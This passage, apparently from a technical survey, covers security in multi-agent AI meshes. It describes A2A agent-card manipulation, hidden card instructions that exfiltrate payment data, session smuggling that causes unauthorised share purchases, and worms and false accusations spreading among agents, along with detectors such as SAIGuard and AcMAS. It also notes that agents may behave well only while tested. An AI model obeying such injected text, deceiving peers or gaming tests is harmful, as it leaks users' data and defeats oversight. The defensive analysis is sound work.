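The host can also choose among genuine answers. Suppose the trading model recommends a certain coin in 10% of its replies, and the host wants to promote that coin. If the host asks the same question 20 times, it has an 88% chance of getting at least one recommendation (1 − 0.9²⁰), which it can publish with a valid proof. A nonce from the peer wouldn't stop this, because the host could put the same nonce in all 20 requests. The notary could number the sessions so that a peer would notice the 19 missing ones, but this would work only if the host had to use a single notary.

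### Which model answered?

A notarised session proves that OpenAI's server returned a certain reply to a request for GPT-4o, but not that GPT-4o wrote it. Grigor and colleagues assume that the company runs the model requested. Running the agent's own code in an enclave leaves the same gap. Jin and colleagues' agent called GPT-5.1 from inside an enclave. Its measured code determined how it contacted the model, but the evidence didn't show what ran on OpenAI's computers.

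The company could close the gap by running the model on protected hardware and signing its measurement, as Omega does. A purely mathematical proof wouldn't require trusting the hardware, but it is far too slow. Grigor and colleagues cite a proof time of about 15 seconds for a network with 61,000 parameters, roughly a million times smaller than a modern language model. Zhou's replay test can be run without the company's help, but it often fails to distinguish one model from another.

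### Approved software in the wrong hands

A measurement identifies the software in an enclave but not who is running it. An impostor or an unregistered agent can run the vendor's published program in its own enclave and obtain a report with the approved measurement. One operator can also obtain valid reports for many Sybil identities. According to Bodea and colleagues, SEV-SNP allows about 500 protected virtual machines on one server, so the hotel owner could run all two hundred review agents on a single machine. A mesh therefore has to tie each enclave's key to a registered operator.

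A correct measurement also doesn't show that the measured model behaves well. If a model with a hidden backdoor is on the approved list, Omega will confirm that this exact model is running. VET has the same limit. If a web page contains an instruction to sell everything and the trading agent's model obeys it, the trace will still prove that the agent made the decision.

Bodea and colleagues acknowledge that protected hardware can't control an agent's behaviour, so Omega checks every tool call and message to another agent against a policy. In one of their examples, hidden text tells a shopping agent that guitars must always be bought in pairs, and a policy that allows only one purchase blocks the second. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a different kind of evidence, which shows whether an agent's actions fit the job somebody authorised. Both approaches need rules that describe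 what the agent should do, and a recommendation to take the partner's toll road might not break any of them.

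## Registered agents that deceive their peers: attacks on the Agent2Agent protocol

An enclave can prove that the route vendor runs approved software, but the planner's agent still has to decide whether to hire the vendor. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), the agent bases that decision largely on the agent card, which the vendor wrote. Researchers at three security companies have shown how an agent can mislead its peers through its card or its messages without using a false identity.

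### How a coordinating agent picks a partner

Suppose a user asks a coordinating agent to book a flight. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, describe what happens next:

1. The coordinating agent collects the cards of possible partners from their web domains, from a catalogue or from addresses that its operator has set.
2. It places the text of those cards in its model's context, alongside the user's request.
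3. The model chooses an agent.
4. The coordinating agent sends the task to that agent and returns the result to the user.

No person reviews the cards. A2A doesn't define what any skill means, and a card lists skills only as names, tags and examples. Ghumare notes that the alternative to letting a model match tasks to agents is a routing table that the operator writes.

Small differences in wording can settle the choice. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, had GPT-4o and Gemini Pro choose agents for 106 flight bookings:

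| Difference between the cards | Which card the models preferred | How often |
|---|---|---|
| One name was three times as long but meant the same | The shorter name | 96.7% |
| One card repeated its description three times | The repeated description | 89.6% |
| One description was positive and the other negative | The positive one | About 98% |
| The descriptions were similar in tone | The slightly more positive one | 84% |

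The second result is the most worrying because repeating a description adds no information. The agent whose description appeared only once got no bookings, because the remaining requests went to a general coordinating agent. The preference for positive descriptions is easier to defend, since a sensible person would also avoid an agent whose card describes it negatively.

Operators therefore have a reason to exaggerate. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) argues that when agents report their own quality, the most dishonest ones get the work. It cites an earlier finding that unverified confidence scores doubled the variation in quality on one kind of task.

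An agent can make a false claim about its abilities without lying. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) gives the example of an agent that offers to summarise the indemnification clauses in a contract but uses a cheap model that writes fluent legal prose and confuses which party indemnifies which. The planner gets no error message and copies the summary into the final document. Asking the agent how good it is wouldn't help much, because language models are poor judges of their own competence.

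### An agent that claims to do everything

*Agent In the Middle*, a post by LevelBlue's SpiderLabs team, describes a test with four dummy agents on one computer. One repeated text, one reported the weather and one converted currencies. The fourth claimed in its agent card to be good at everything and asked for priority on every task. The user asked what a British pound was worth in dollars.

The coordinating agent's model chose the agent with the exaggerated card, even though its own written reasoning described the currency converter as the direct match. A real attacker in that position could collect the user's data or return a slightly wrong exchange rate. The attacker didn't need a false identity, since the chosen agent was named "RogueAgent".

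LevelBlue shows one run and doesn't name the model, so the test proves only that the attack can work. It also doesn't separate the effect of the exaggeration from that of the request for priority, although the results from Qiao and colleagues suggest that flattering wording alone can be enough. The test used a card address that A2A replaced in July 2025, but there is newer evidence that such attacks can work. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar in which manipulated cards redirected coordinating agents to an attacker's address.

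At least one real operator has tried something similar. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid agent cards. Two reviewers independently labelled the cards and agreed that one was malicious. The operator of a cryptocurrency agent had published it on its own domain and under its own name, with a request that coordinating agents recommend its agent first. The reviewers eventually classed another 27 cards as suspicious and 282 as harmless. Cards on private networks wouldn't appear in this count.

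### Instructions hidden in a card

Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning*, published in March 2026, describes a simulated hotel booking. The coordinating agent had already downloaded its possible partners' cards, including a hotel agent's card that contained hidden instructions. The user then supplied a name, a destination, travel dates and payment card details.

The model received all of this with the stored cards and a list of tools, one of which could send data to any web address. It treated the text in the hotel's card as an instruction and sent the whole booking to the attacker. It then passed the task to the hotel agent as usual, so the user had little reason to suspect anything.

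The hotel agent could have been genuine and used its real name. If it had won the booking, it would probably have received much of this data anyway. The greater danger is that the model reads every stored card, including those of agents it doesn't choose. A weather agent's card could, in principle, cause payment details from a hotel booking to leak.

Keysight does not name a model or give a success rate. It also sells a testing product that includes this attack, so it benefits if companies worry about the attack.

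### Session smuggling

In October 2025, Unit 42 published an attack that doesn't depend on the Agent Card. The researchers built a financial assistant that could view a user's investments and buy shares, and a malicious research assistant that answered questions about the market. They used Google's Agent Development Kit, according to eSecurity Planet's *When AI Agents Go Rogue*. When the user asked for news about the AI market, the financial assistant passed the request to the research assistant.

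Before it answered, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions that got the financial assistant to disclose its instructions, tools and whole conversation with the user. In another test, the research assistant added requirements to the news task that led the financial assistant to buy 10 shares without the user's knowledge. That test assumed the attacker already knew the financial assistant's tools, which the questions in the earlier test would have revealed. In both tests the research assistant still delivered the news summary, which is all a normal chat window would have shown the user.

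Unit 42 calls this agent session smuggling. A2A keeps a task open over many messages and lets an agent pause it to ask for missing information, so a question partway through the task looks normal. The attacker's agent can also adapt each question to the previous answer. Unit 42 had not seen the attack outside its own tests. It attributes the problem to trust between agents, not to a flaw in A2A.

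A small test by Qiao and colleagues also suggests that persistence works. A single request failed to extract a secret key from a group of agents in all five attempts, but repeating the request up to 15 times succeeded in three of five. The requests came from a user instead of a peer, and the model was small, so the test only weakly supports Unit 42's result.

### The same attacks by a certified agent

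The route vendor could use these methods even if it held a genuine certificate, proved its legal identity and ran approved software in an enclave. It could exaggerate in its card, hide an instruction there, or ask the planner's agent which other suppliers the company uses and what it pays them. Every identity check would still pass, because the messages would in fact come from the route vendor.

This makes the vendor a rogue member. Registration would let the planner's company know whom to complain about or sue afterwards, but it would not have stopped the planner's agent from answering the questions.

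### What a signature on a card covers

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets an agent sign its card and recommends that other agents verify at least one signature before they trust a card, but it requires neither. The signature covers everything in the card, including the description and skills, except the signatures field itself.

The specification leaves each client to decide whose key to trust. Since a fraudster can sign its own card and publish the matching key, a client is safer using a list of keys it already trusts. On a mesh, the registration authority could supply this list. The *card signing* guide for AG2, an open-source agent framework, describes a client that also checks cards from registries and its own cache. One valid signature is enough, so an operator can sign with both its old and new keys while switching between them.

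Some software can't make this check with the card it receives. Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, a product reference, describes a trimmed card with five fields and no place for a signature. A signature sent separately would not match the trimmed card, because fields have been removed.

| | LevelBlue | Keysight | Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker used | Exaggerated card | Instructions in a card | Messages during a task |
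| What the attacker gained | A task meant for another agent | Personal and payment data | Private conversation and settings, and an unauthorised share purchase |
| False identity needed | No | No | No |
| Would a signature stop it? | Only if the attacker lacks the signing key | Only if the attacker lacks the signing key | No |

The exception in the table matters because LevelBlue imagines an attacker who has broken into an honest operator's agent and rewritten its card. The altered card will fail signature verification if the operator keeps the signing key on another machine, but if the agent signs its own card, the intruder can sign the new version too. Tying the card to a workload identity, as Kagenti does with SPIRE, shows which program published it but not whether its claims are true.

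Unit 42 recommends signed cards because they prevent impersonation and leave a record of who took part. It acknowledges that they don't protect against a trusted agent that turns malicious.

### Treating cards as data

Keysight blames its attack on systems that put card text into the model's context without a firm boundary. The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to obey text from outside. Qiao and colleagues tested such warnings on an agent that summarised web pages with hidden instructions, running each version 50 times:

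| Safeguard in the agent's instructions | Attacks that changed its behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| A list of things not to do | 100% |
| A warning to expect attacks | 64% |
| The same list, plus a specific way to respond | 4% |
| A strictly defined role | 0% |

The strictly defined role failed against 36% of attacks that tried to give the agent a new identity, although it looks perfect here. An attacker who knew about a safeguard could also write instructions to get around it.

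A stronger remedy is to limit what the model can do while it reads cards. An operator could give it no tools or personal data and accept only an agent's ID as its answer. Ordinary software would then send the task to that agent. With these limits, the model in Keysight's test would have had no payment details or any tool to leak them.

LevelBlue's agent could still have won the currency task, because the model would have chosen among the cards. For sensitive work, the operator could instead use a fixed routing table, such as one that sends all payments to a known agent. This would give up some of A2A's main benefit, that agents can find new partners by themselves.

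### Testing claimed abilities

A coordinating agent or the registration authority can also test an applicant on tasks with known answers. *TessIndex* (2026) proposes verifying claims in advance and storing proof of the result in a record that nobody can alter. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* finds no comparable mechanisms in current agent protocols.

Suppose an agent claims to be right 95% of the time but is right only 70% of the time. If passing a test requires at least 18 correct answers out of 20, this agent has about a 4% chance of passing, while an agent that is right 95% of the time has a 92% chance. Even this short test would separate them fairly well.

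Testing would probably have exposed LevelBlue's agent, which couldn't convert currencies, but it would not have exposed Unit 42's research assistant, which did the job the user wanted. A dishonest agent may also recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Mixing test questions with real work makes the test harder to recognise.

### Human approval

Unit 42 considers human approval the most effective defence for sensitive actions. The software around the model should pause the task and ask the user through a channel that the model can't influence, such as a fixed part of the app or a phone notification. A user who had asked only for market news would presumably reject a request to buy 10 shares.

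User approval is much less useful against leaks. The financial assistant disclosed its conversation history by answering questions, and few users would agree to approve every message between two agents. Unit 42 suggests that the assistant compare each message with the user's original request and end the conversation if the messages stray too far from it. If the user asked for market news, a request to buy shares is clearly off topic, but a question about the user's investments is harder to judge because a good research agent might ask it too.

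A2A lets an agent pause a task and ask the client for permission, and the client can pass the request on to a person. But the requesting agent also writes the explanation, so a malicious one could describe a share purchase as a routine step. The person should therefore see the exact action, amount and recipient, taken from the software that will carry out the action.

### Scanning cards at registration

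A registration authority could inspect each card before it admits the agent. Cisco offers an open-source scanner that combines five methods, including matching known attack patterns, checking against the A2A specification and having a language model read the text. Cisco's announcement gives no detection rates.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues measured how well language models do this job. They took 60 harmless cards from the internet and made ten manipulated versions of each. Some versions gave orders or inflated the agent's abilities. Others listed skills that were harmless separately but dangerous together, or tried to talk the scanner into approving the card. The researchers also tested the models on all 310 real cards. Five of the nine models give an idea of the range:

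| Model | Manipulated cards caught | False alarms on the 60 originals | False alarms on the 282 harmless real cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 5.0% | 25.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 15.0% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 33.7% | 5.0% | 14.9% |

Claude Opus 4.8 flagged about 73 of the 282 harmless real cards, but only 3 of the 60 originals, which were a random sample of those cards. That gap is too large to be chance, so an authority should plan for the higher rates. At those rates, GPT-5.5 would send about 250 of 5,000 honest applicants to staff for a second look, and Claude Haiku 4.5 would send nearly 2,300.

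GPT-5.5's results also suggest that newer models may be harder to fool than those in the early demonstrations. But the scanner only had to look for manipulation, and the study didn't test whether the same models would resist these cards while choosing a partner.

An operator can replace a harmless card after registration, so the authority has to scan every new version. A2A also lets an agent show logged-in callers a fuller card, whose contents may depend on the caller, so the authority might see an honest version while a competitor's agent sees another. Members could scan these cards themselves or send copies to the authority. Unit 42's research assistant could have passed all these scans, because its attack began only after it received a task.

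## Detecting rogue members by their behaviour

A mesh has to watch how its members behave to catch an agent that attacks only in conversation, as Unit 42's research assistant did. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test, on a live internal network of more than 100 agents, of how far harm can spread among legitimate members.

### Four attacks on a live network

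Each agent worked for a human user and ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a GPT-5-class model. A timer activated it every few minutes so that it could act without a request. The agents posted in a public forum, sent each other direct messages, scheduled meetings and traded goods. They also voted on each other's posts, and an agent with a low reputation lost access to some tools. The agents had been interacting for weeks before the test.

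One attack was a worm. The researchers sent a single message that asked an agent to hand over private data about its user's wallet and pass the same request on to another agent. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over 12 minutes, until the agents reached their limits on actions. It used up more than 100 model calls, which the victims' users had to pay for. (In a later post, Microsoft Research writes that such messages spread through more than 100 agents, but the original account supports only six.)

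Another attack spread a false accusation. The attacker persuaded a reputable agent to post that a third agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to upvote and comment. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented supporting evidence. An agent that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes.

The researchers also registered three agents with official-sounding names, using only the ordinary registration process. Each contacted the same victim about an invented audit and named the other two as colleagues who could confirm it. Many of the agents targeted this way complied. One received the three messages within eight seconds and replied by listing five agents it had been talking to and summarizing each conversation. Another added the attacker's text to its own instructions.

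In the remaining attack, the attacker asked an intermediary to help the target settle in and to report back, and never contacted the target directly. The intermediary wrote its own friendly questionnaire, which contained nothing that pointed to the attacker. Over five messages, the target disclosed its user's medical schedule, pharmacy, emergency contact and disability accommodation.

A few agents became more cautious without being told to. One, which had been instructed only to protect its user's private data, began to post warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a manifesto about privacy that became a top post in the forum, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research gives no figures for how much this helped. The effect also depended on agents' tendency to adopt what their peers repeat, which had spread the false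 accusation too.

An identity check would have accepted every agent in these tests, and watching individual agents might not have helped much either. In the false accusation, the reputable agent wrote 108 of the 299 comments, more than any other participant, while the attacker never posted. A monitor that ranked agents by suspicious conduct would probably have ranked a victim first. The friendly questionnaire looked harmless to anyone who couldn't see the message that prompted it.

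### Graph detectors

Researchers have been building automatic detectors for groups of agents since early 2025. The early detectors represent the group as a graph, with agents as points and messages as links, and look for agents that don't fit. *G-Safeguard* (2025) trained its detector on labelled examples of attacks. *BlindGuard* (2025) needed no labels because its detector learned what normal agents do. XG-Guard, the detector in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), examines individual words as well as whole sentences.

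All three judge an agent by what it has already written, and then cut it off. *G-Safeguard* acknowledges that some other agents are already compromised by the time it identifies an attacker. Cutting off the attacker also doesn't recover any data it may already have obtained, such as a password or a medical schedule.

### SAIGuard: testing a message before delivery

In *SAIGuard*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to stop harmful messages before they arrive. In a pilot with six agents, they attacked one agent through its tools and measured how far each agent's state moved from its state in a normal run. No agent's state moved by more than 3%, but the group's combined state moved by about 52%. They concluded that a detector should monitor the whole group as well as each agent.

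SAIGuard works as follows:

1. It converts each agent's role, memory, tools and past messages into a list of numbers, the agent's state.
2. When a message is on its way to an agent, SAIGuard adds the message to that agent's state in a simulated copy of the group. The real agent hasn't received it yet.
3. A graph neural network updates each simulated agent's state from the states of its neighbours. It does this twice, to imitate two rounds of conversation.
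4. A decoder tries to reconstruct the resulting states, both for each agent and for the group. Its training data came only from normal runs, so it should reconstruct normal states well and abnormal ones badly.
5. If the reconstruction error for the group or for any agent is above a threshold, SAIGuard holds the message back.

SAIGuard handles harmful messages without removing any agent from the group. It blocks those that come from outside the group. If somebody altered a message between two agents, it deletes the message and prompts the sender to write it again.

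The threshold comes from the errors in normal runs:

threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of an error from the median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the errors follow a bell curve. Suppose five normal runs give errors of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The median is 1.0 and the MAD is 0.1, so the threshold is about 1.44. If the last error were 12 instead of 1.2, the threshold would stay the same. A rule based on the mean and standard deviation would raise the threshold above 16 and miss many attacks.

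Shi and colleagues tested groups of eight agents with three attacks in each. They connected the agents in four arrangements (chain, tree, star and random) and ran most tests on GPT-4o-mini. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over the four arrangements. XG-Guard was the strongest of the six earlier detectors they tried.

| Attack | No defence | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
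| Instructions hidden in a prompt | 19.3% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| Manipulated tools | 54.1% | 17.5% | 9.6% |
| False entries in memory | 51.2% | 39.0% | 3.4% |
| Messages altered in transit | 14.0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Average | 34.6% | 16.5% | 5.4% |

SAIGuard's advantage was largest against false memories and very small against hidden instructions. Groups using SAIGuard also averaged 89.8% accuracy on their work under attack, compared with 80.1% for those using XG-Guard. In further tests with 20, 50 and 80 agents, SAIGuard again let the fewest attacks through.

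The simulation improves detection less than its role in the design suggests. On the memory attack, removing it lowered the share of harmful messages that SAIGuard caught from 99.0% to 96.7%, and the share of flagged messages that were harmful from 98.4% to 95.2%.

The threshold could cause more false alarms in practice for two reasons. Shi and colleagues set it on the same normal runs they used to train the decoder, and a decoder usually does better on familiar data than on new data. SAIGuard also flags a message if the error for any agent is too high, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of agents. If the errors followed a bell curve and were independent, each comparison would have a 0.135% chance of a false alarm. That adds up to about 1.2% per message with eight agents and 10% with 80. With 10,000 agents, SAIGuard would flag practically every message. Real errors aren't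 independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a large mesh would need a higher threshold, which would miss more attacks.

### AcMAS: looking inside the model

An agent can also write harmless-looking text while working towards a wrong answer. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents AcMAS, a system that ignores the text and examines activations, the numbers that a model's layers compute as it writes. AcMAS takes the last layer's activations at the end of each response as a vector, *h*, and scales it to length 1.

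AcMAS first averages the scaled activations from normal runs to find their centre, *μ*. It then computes how far each new response is from that centre:

δ = 1 − (h ÷ ‖h‖) · μ

Here ‖h‖ is the length of *h*, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A real list has thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the centre is (0.8, 0.6). A response with activations (3, 4) scales to (0.6, 0.8), so its δ is 1 − 0.96, or 0.04. A response with activations (0, 5) scales to (0, 1), so its δ is 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. AcMAS flags any response with δ above 0.12, so it would flag only the second.

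It then corrects the flagged agent instead of disconnecting it. It shifts the agent's activations towards the centre, moving them further when δ is larger, and has the model write the response again.

Xu and colleagues ran their main tests on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. These tests covered five kinds of task under attack. In one version all agents responded in fixed rounds, and in the other each agent responded whenever it had work to do. The researchers also tried DeepSeek-V3, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with groups of 8 to 80 agents, and reported accuracy above 97% on all four models.

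| Detector | Fixed rounds: attackers caught | Fixed rounds: false alarms | No fixed rounds: attackers caught | No fixed rounds: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 93–95% | 4–6% | 92–94% | 5–7% |
| G-Safeguard | 78–82% | 20–26% | 49–55% | 45–50% |
| BlindGuard | 59–63% | 30–35% | 37–42% | 52–56% |

The last two columns matter most for a mesh, where agents from different operators don't take turns. The graph detectors rely on all agents responding in rounds, and were close to useless without rounds. BlindGuard flagged honest agents more often than attackers. AcMAS's performance hardly changed, because it evaluates each response separately.

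Correction also did less damage than isolation. In one test, five specialised agents each handled one step of a research question, so the group needed all of them. The group finished 68% of its tasks when G-Safeguard removed the agents it suspected, and 96% with AcMAS.

However, Xu and colleagues found that AcMAS can fail completely when the agents' work changes. When they computed the centre from agents that answered common-sense questions and then switched to agents that used tools, AcMAS flagged every honest agent. The false alarm rate was still 100% after they added 100 normal examples of the new work, and it took 300 to bring the rate down to 7%. Computing a new centre from scratch would be quicker, since they estimate that 50 to 100 examples are enough.

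### Would these detectors work on an open mesh?

Whoever runs a mesh can't normally see its members' activations. Only the route vendor, or the company that hosts its model, can see the activations of the vendor's agent. A dishonest vendor could run an honest copy of its agent and submit that copy's activations. An enclave that measured the model and ran AcMAS next to it might prevent this, but nobody in these studies has tried it. AcMAS is much better suited to the use Xu and colleagues designed it for, in which an organisation runs open models itself and wants to know whether somebody has tampered with its agents.

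SAIGuard also needs more access than a mesh usually has, because its representation of each agent includes the agent's memory and tools. Its remedies depend on the sender being honest. If the vendor's agent sends a harmful message on purpose, asking it to rewrite the message won't help.

Both detectors need examples of normal behaviour in advance. Inside one company, an administrator can record a few hundred normal runs. On an open mesh, a new member may do work that nobody has recorded, and its operator may be the only source of examples. A rogue operator could supply examples in which its agent already misbehaves, and the detector would then treat that misbehaviour as normal. AcMAS also needs examples of known attacks, because Xu and colleagues chose its threshold using agents they had labelled as honest or compromised.

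The tests provide little evidence about groups whose membership changes. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 197 works on the security of groups of agents and found 44 whose main purpose was evaluation. In 42, the membership was fixed from the start. The other two let agents create a limited number of new ones, all under one administrator. None tested what happens when unknown agents keep joining and leaving.

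The attacks in these tests also visibly affect the group's work, for example by causing a wrong answer or a tool call that nobody asked for. The vendor that passes its customers' travel plans to a competitor, however, could give perfect directions and send the plans over a connection outside the mesh. Even a visible action may be ambiguous. Canale and Soulis, whose scanner looks for unregistered agents, point out that whether a tool is authorised depends on identity and policy, not on behaviour. For example, a transfer of customer data that would be theft by one agent could be a contractual duty for another.

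*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) suggests that activations may also be a weaker signal than AcMAS's results imply. The study used activations to find customer-service agents that had quietly failed at their tasks. Given one failed and one successful run, its monitor scored the failed run higher 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 62% for failures with no visible sign of trouble. The comparison with AcMAS is loose because these agents were not attacking anyone, but a rogue agent that conceals its actions probably resembles the failures with no visible sign.

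### Ten rogue agents among 10,000

When nearly all the agents in a mesh are honest, even an excellent detector can flag more honest agents than rogue ones. Suppose a mesh has 10,000 agents, of which 10 are rogue. A detector that catches 95% of rogue agents and falsely flags 1% of honest ones will flag, on average, 9.5 rogue agents and about 100 honest ones. About 91% of the flagged agents are therefore honest.

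If *r* is the share of agents that are rogue, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false alarm rate, then

share of flagged agents that are rogue = r × d ÷ (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

The next table applies this formula to the same mesh, using measured rates from one of Xu and colleagues' tasks.

| Detector | Catches | False alarms | Rogue agents flagged | Honest agents flagged | Share of flagged agents that are rogue |
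|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| AcMAS, fixed rounds | 95% | 4% | 9.5 | 400 | 2.3% |
| AcMAS, no fixed rounds | 94% | 5% | 9.4 | 500 | 1.8% |
| G-Safeguard, no fixed rounds | 55% | 45% | 5.5 | 4,496 | 0.1% |

This doesn't show up in laboratory tests because such a large share of their agents are attackers. With three attackers among eight agents, 93% of the agents that AcMAS flagged would be rogue. With the same error rates on the mesh of 10,000, only about 2% of the agents it flagged would be.

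Naagarajan and Streif set their monitor to raise false alarms on 10% of successful runs. They calculated that a quarter of its alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, but only 6% would be correct if 1% failed.

Checking more often increases the number of honest agents flagged. If the detector in the first row checks every agent once a day, and its errors are independent from day to day, it will flag about 26% of honest agents, or roughly 2,600, at least once in a month. In practice, it would probably flag the same unusual but honest agents repeatedly, so fewer operators would be affected, but those few would face constant false alarms.

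For half of the flagged agents to be rogue, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. The operator of the mesh could achieve this by raising the threshold, but would then miss more rogue agents. A second check is more promising. If the operator ran an independent test with the same error rates on the 109 suspects, about 10 would remain, of which nine would be rogue. The second test has to use different evidence, because another detector that measures unusual behaviour would also flag an honest agent with an unusual job.

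A person can read the logs as a second check. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using a monitor to rank runs for human review, not to replace it. At half an hour per agent, reviewing 109 agents would take about 55 hours, and reviewing the 409 that AcMAS flags would take over 200. A mesh with a small staff could start with the agents that have the highest monitor scores or can do the most damage. Trust scores could help set that order, but a low trust score shouldn't count as separate evidence if it reflects the same event as the flag.

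### Quarantine

Quarantine cuts a suspected agent off from its peers during an investigation. Microsoft Research recommends it when something appears to be spreading from agent to agent. On the mesh of 10,000, quarantining every agent on the list for a day would stop fewer than 10 rogue agents for that day, while honest operators would lose about 100 days of their agents' work. That might be acceptable during a worm outbreak, but it would be a poor routine measure, and operators would soon demand that the detector be turned off. Canale and Soulis expect a detector that keeps interrupting honest users to lose those users' trust within a day.

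A partial quarantine is less disruptive. The gateway could stop a suspected agent from making payments, reading private data or contacting new peers, but let it finish harmless work for existing peers. If the route vendor's agent were innocent, its customers would still get their directions. The quarantine should also end automatically after a few hours unless a reviewer extends it, so that a backlog of cases doesn't turn a false alarm into a long suspension.

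Human review is too slow to stop a worm that moves to a new agent every few minutes, so Microsoft Research also suggests limiting how fast agents can send messages and how many times a message can be forwarded. These limits apply to every agent, so nobody has to identify the rogue ones first. A limit of two forwards would have stopped the worm after three agents instead of six.

But a forwarding limit works only if the mesh can detect that one message led to another. The intermediary in the questionnaire attack wrote a new message in its own words instead of forwarding the original, so a simple counter would have restarted at zero. The gateway would have to record which incoming message an agent was working on when it sent each outgoing one. This would require either the agent's cooperation or access to all its traffic, and the traffic records would be sensitive.

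### Appeals

When 100 of the 109 agents on a list are honest, the mesh needs a quick way for operators to clear their agents. The operator should receive the messages or actions that caused the alarm. An honest operator can check a flagged payment against a contract, but can't respond to an AcMAS distance of 0.15 on its own. XG-Guard has an advantage here because it marks the words that made a response look suspicious. Someone other than the person who ordered the quarantine should hear the appeal, and a successful appeal should restore both the agent's access and its reputation.

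Complaints from other agents are weak evidence, however many there are. In Microsoft Research's test, 42 agents joined a discussion that accused an innocent one, and some made up things they claimed to have seen. If a mesh quarantined agents after ten complaints, an attacker could use the rule to remove a competitor. A vote among members has a similar weakness. Classical methods for reaching agreement among computers that may lie guarantee a correct result only if fewer than a third are faulty. As Yang and colleagues illustrate, three malicious agents among seven are too many, and an attacker who can easily register Sybil identities can add more.

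The mesh should also keep a record of alarms it dismissed. Naagarajan and Streif warn that somebody could use a lightweight monitor to find failing runs and quietly drop them, so they want the alarms to stay in the audit trail. An operator could hide its own misbehaving agents in the same way.

### Revocation and repair

A detector's alarm should never be enough to revoke a certificate. If the mesh revoked the certificates of all 109 flagged agents, about 100 honest operators would lose their identities and reputations, while the rogue ones could apply again under new names. Revocation should require evidence another person can check, such as a signed log of the agent sending customer data to an address it had no right to use.

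The reviewer also has to find out whether the operator or somebody else caused the harm. The reputable agent that posted the false accusation had been manipulated without its user's knowledge. The right response is to stop that agent, correct its instructions or memory, and let it return. An operator that designed its agent to steal should lose the certificate, and the mesh should check the operator's other agents too. The two agents may look the same from the outside until somebody traces the messages to their source.

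Removing the attacker doesn't undo the damage. Yang and colleagues found that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention and containment, although harmful content can survive in memories, files and credentials that other agents have copied. In the false audit, one victim had added the attacker's text to its own instructions. Revoking all three fake auditors afterwards would not have stopped that agent from following the text, and its own certificate would still have been valid.

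## Combining the checks: InterSAGE and the Agent Trust Infrastructure

Behaviour monitors flag many honest agents for each rogue one, so a mesh also needs to restrict in advance what agents can do. Two designs from 2026 try to do this by combining identity, permissions and logs in one system. InterSAGE sets out how two agents should check each other before they start work. The Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI) adds its checks one at a time, and its designers measured how many attacks each check stopped.

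### InterSAGE's identity cards

In *InterSAGE*, published in August 2026, a Global Agent Registry acts as both the RA and the CA. It issues each agent an identity card, which differs from an A2A agent card in that the registry checks and signs its contents. The card ties the agent's public key to its developer, a hash of its code, the person who operates it and the environment it runs in. It also limits the agent's permissions. The developer declares every permission the software could need, the operator chooses some of them, and the registry confirms that the operator hasn't added any others.

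This signed maximum protects against careless administrators. Suppose somebody at the route vendor edits a policy file and accidentally allows the agent to use every tool. InterSAGE's designers argue that in AgentMesh, which relies on policies that operators can edit at any time, the agent would gain those tools at once. An agent with an InterSAGE card would still have only the permissions on the card.

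An agent can create helper agents, each with its own key and card. A helper can't have a permission that its parent lacks, and its card can't outlast the parent's. Revoking the parent's card also revokes the cards of all its helpers.

A separate program called a kernel holds each agent's private key and signs on the agent's behalf. The agent never handles the key, so an attacker who tricks the model can't make it reveal the key.

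### The handshake, message by message

Suppose the planner's agent wants to hire the route vendor's agent. InterSAGE calls their handshake mutual attestation, and it has ten steps:

1. The planner's agent asks its kernel to open a session.
2. The kernel looks up both agents' identity cards in the registry. It checks that the registry signed each card and hasn't revoked it, and that neither card has expired.
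3. The kernel picks a random number that is valid for 60 seconds, signs it, and sends the number and the signature to the vendor's kernel.
4. The vendor's kernel checks the signature against the public key on the planner's card. It then picks and signs a random number of its own.
5. The vendor's kernel sends back its number and signature, and the planner's kernel checks them against the vendor's card.
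6. The permissions that appear on both cards become the upper limit for the session.
7. The vendor's own rules can narrow this further. For example, the vendor may deal only with agents from certain developers.
8. The session gets the permissions that remain.
9. Both kernels hash the two numbers and the two signatures together to get a shared secret.
10. Each kernel issues a session token that contains the permissions, the secret and an expiry time.

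The token is tied to one running copy of the agent and stops working when that copy shuts down. A thief who copied the token to another machine shouldn't be able to use it there.

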